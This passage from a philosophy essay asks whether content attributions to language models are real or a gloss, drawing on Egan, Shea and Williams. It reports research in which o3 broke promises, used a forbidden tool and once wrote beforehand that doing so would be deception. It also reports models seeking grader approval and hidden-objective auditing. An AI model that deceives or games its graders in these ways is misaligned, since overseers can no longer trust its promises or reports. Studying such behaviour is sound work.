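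Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their results for o3 come from a single training run, and that training on the documents may have changed more than what the models had learned about the grader. They also report that the method gave a partly wrong answer in a trial where the right answer was known. A model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because that training hadn't fully worked.

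The method has a precedent in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Højmark and colleagues report that it used invented documents to teach models what reward models (networks that score outputs during training) prefer, and that the models then acted on those preferences. An auditor could describe the resulting objective as pleasing reward models or as a set of separate habits. Only the first description gives reason to expect that a model will act, without any practice, on a further preference mentioned in a new document.

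Some conclusions from this research require a choice among contents, and others don't.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Changing the documents changes how often the model breaks promises | Counts of its behaviour |
| The effect grew during training | The same counts at several stages |
| Some internal activity linked to grading contributes | Correlations and an intervention on that activity |
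| The model wants the grader's approval for its own sake | Evidence of what it would do if graders lost their power over it |
| The model wants approval, not a high score | A choice of content, unless a test can separate the two |

The first two conclusions describe the main results. They depend on what the documents mean, but the documents are in English and their meaning isn't in dispute. Other models also provide some evidence for the third. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that probes inside Claude Fable 5 could distinguish training environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Steering against the activity that Anthropic labelled as representing the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

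Their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means, for instance to avoid modification. This difference is important for safety, and it concerns what the model would do, not only how we label it. A model that wants approval as a means has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect it, while one that wants approval for its own sake might keep trying. Researchers might have trouble designing a test that separates the two.

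Højmark and colleagues say their documents change a model's *beliefs* about the grader. Egan's account allows this way of speaking. The that-clause "that the grader rewards completion" picks out whatever the documents changed in the model, and this description is useful because the same change affects both promises and reports.

### Whether a gloss is enough for lying

Realists can object that lying and misaligned goals are defined by content. Roughly, someone lies when they assert what they believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. A goal is misaligned if its content conflicts with what people want. If content depends partly on the purposes of whoever describes the model, two investigators with different purposes could disagree about whether it lied, and neither would be wrong.

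Goldstein and Levinstein observe that much of the worry about AI safety rests on the assumption that AI systems will have goals and a perspective on how to achieve them. If AI systems can't have these, researchers may need a different understanding of what would make such systems safe. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue more generally that fallible rational agents must have real representations, because learning from a mistake requires having misrepresented something.

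Shea's recent work adds a condition on goals. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* explains that realists usually attribute representations to a system one at a time. Shea argues that if the system is an agent, its representations must also cohere, and it needs some mechanism that keeps them coherent. *Representation and Agency* (Shea 2026) concludes that engineers who want to build AI agents must give them capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose. On this view, finding one feature for deception and another for reward wouldn't show that a model has a deceptive goal. Even the results for o3 don't meet Shea's condition, since Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular kind of task and not as a general trait.

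The deflationist replies that risk depends on what a model does and would do, which doesn't vary with the gloss. Suppose one investigator says the late o3 model wants the grader's approval and another says it wants a high score. They should take the same precautions if they agree about how it would behave in every situation and after every intervention. If they disagree about some situation, they can test it, or at least treat both possibilities as risks. Egan says content isn't strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science, and the deflationist extends this claim to the assessment of danger.

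People can also recognize much of what makes something a lie from the conversation, without examining any feature. A villain's false statement in a story isn't the model's lie, because nobody is supposed to believe it. The o3 model made a promise in English and then used the forbidden tool, and in one case it wrote beforehand that this would be deception. These words have their ordinary meaning whatever the model's internal states represent. That doesn't show whether they helped cause the action, and Højmark and colleagues warn that models' written reasoning often doesn't match what they do.

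The reply works well for risk, as long as people remember how incomplete their knowledge of the causal facts is. Developers can't test a model in every situation, so they have to extrapolate, and "it seeks reward" is a compact guess about situations they haven't tried. A deflationist can say that if the guess is wrong, it is wrong about the model's causal organization. But the guess can be badly wrong, and getting it right is just as important if the description is a gloss.

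The reply works less well for moral questions. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that harming someone involves frustrating their desires. If that view is right and language models have desires, we can't know what harms the models without knowing what they desire. Suppose developers mistakenly give a model a high score for work its grader disapproved of. Whether this satisfied the model's desire depends on whether it wanted the score or the approval, and we can't find that out by counting the risks to other people. The same difficulty arises for human desires if Egan is right about those too.

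### Two theses called deflationism

In discussions of language models, "deflationism" often means something different from Egan's view. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the word for the view that no attribution of mental states to language models is accurate or appropriate, and calls the opposing view *inflationism*. Beckmann and Queloz criticize a "deflationary view" on which language models rely on superficial statistics and understand nothing. Millière and Buckner likewise call an account deflationary if it explains the models' abilities by memorization and shallow pattern matching. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* has a title similar to that of the 2025 paper but concerns a view closer to Egan's.

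Egan's thesis is about what we do when we attribute content to anything, including a human brain. It doesn't imply that language models lack beliefs any more than it implies that people lack them. Someone who accepts it can say that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia in the same sense that a geography teacher does, provided the attribution is equally useful in both cases.

But a realist about content can doubt that language models represent anything beyond text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a finding that words for similar colours produce similar activity in some models. This pattern partly matches the similarities between the colours themselves. Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for the models to represent colours, because it might be a coincidence or a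 by-product of some other match, such as one with how people use colour words. The model would also have to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. Williams considers it possible that language models meet this condition. A realist who thought they didn't would be a deflationist in the sense used in *Deflating Deflationism*, while rejecting Egan's deflationism entirely.

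The reverse combination is possible too. *Deflating Deflationism* favours a modest inflationism, which accepts attributions of mental states to language models if they are metaphysically undemanding. An attribution of belief that only picks out a causal complex, as Egan proposes, would be a good candidate.
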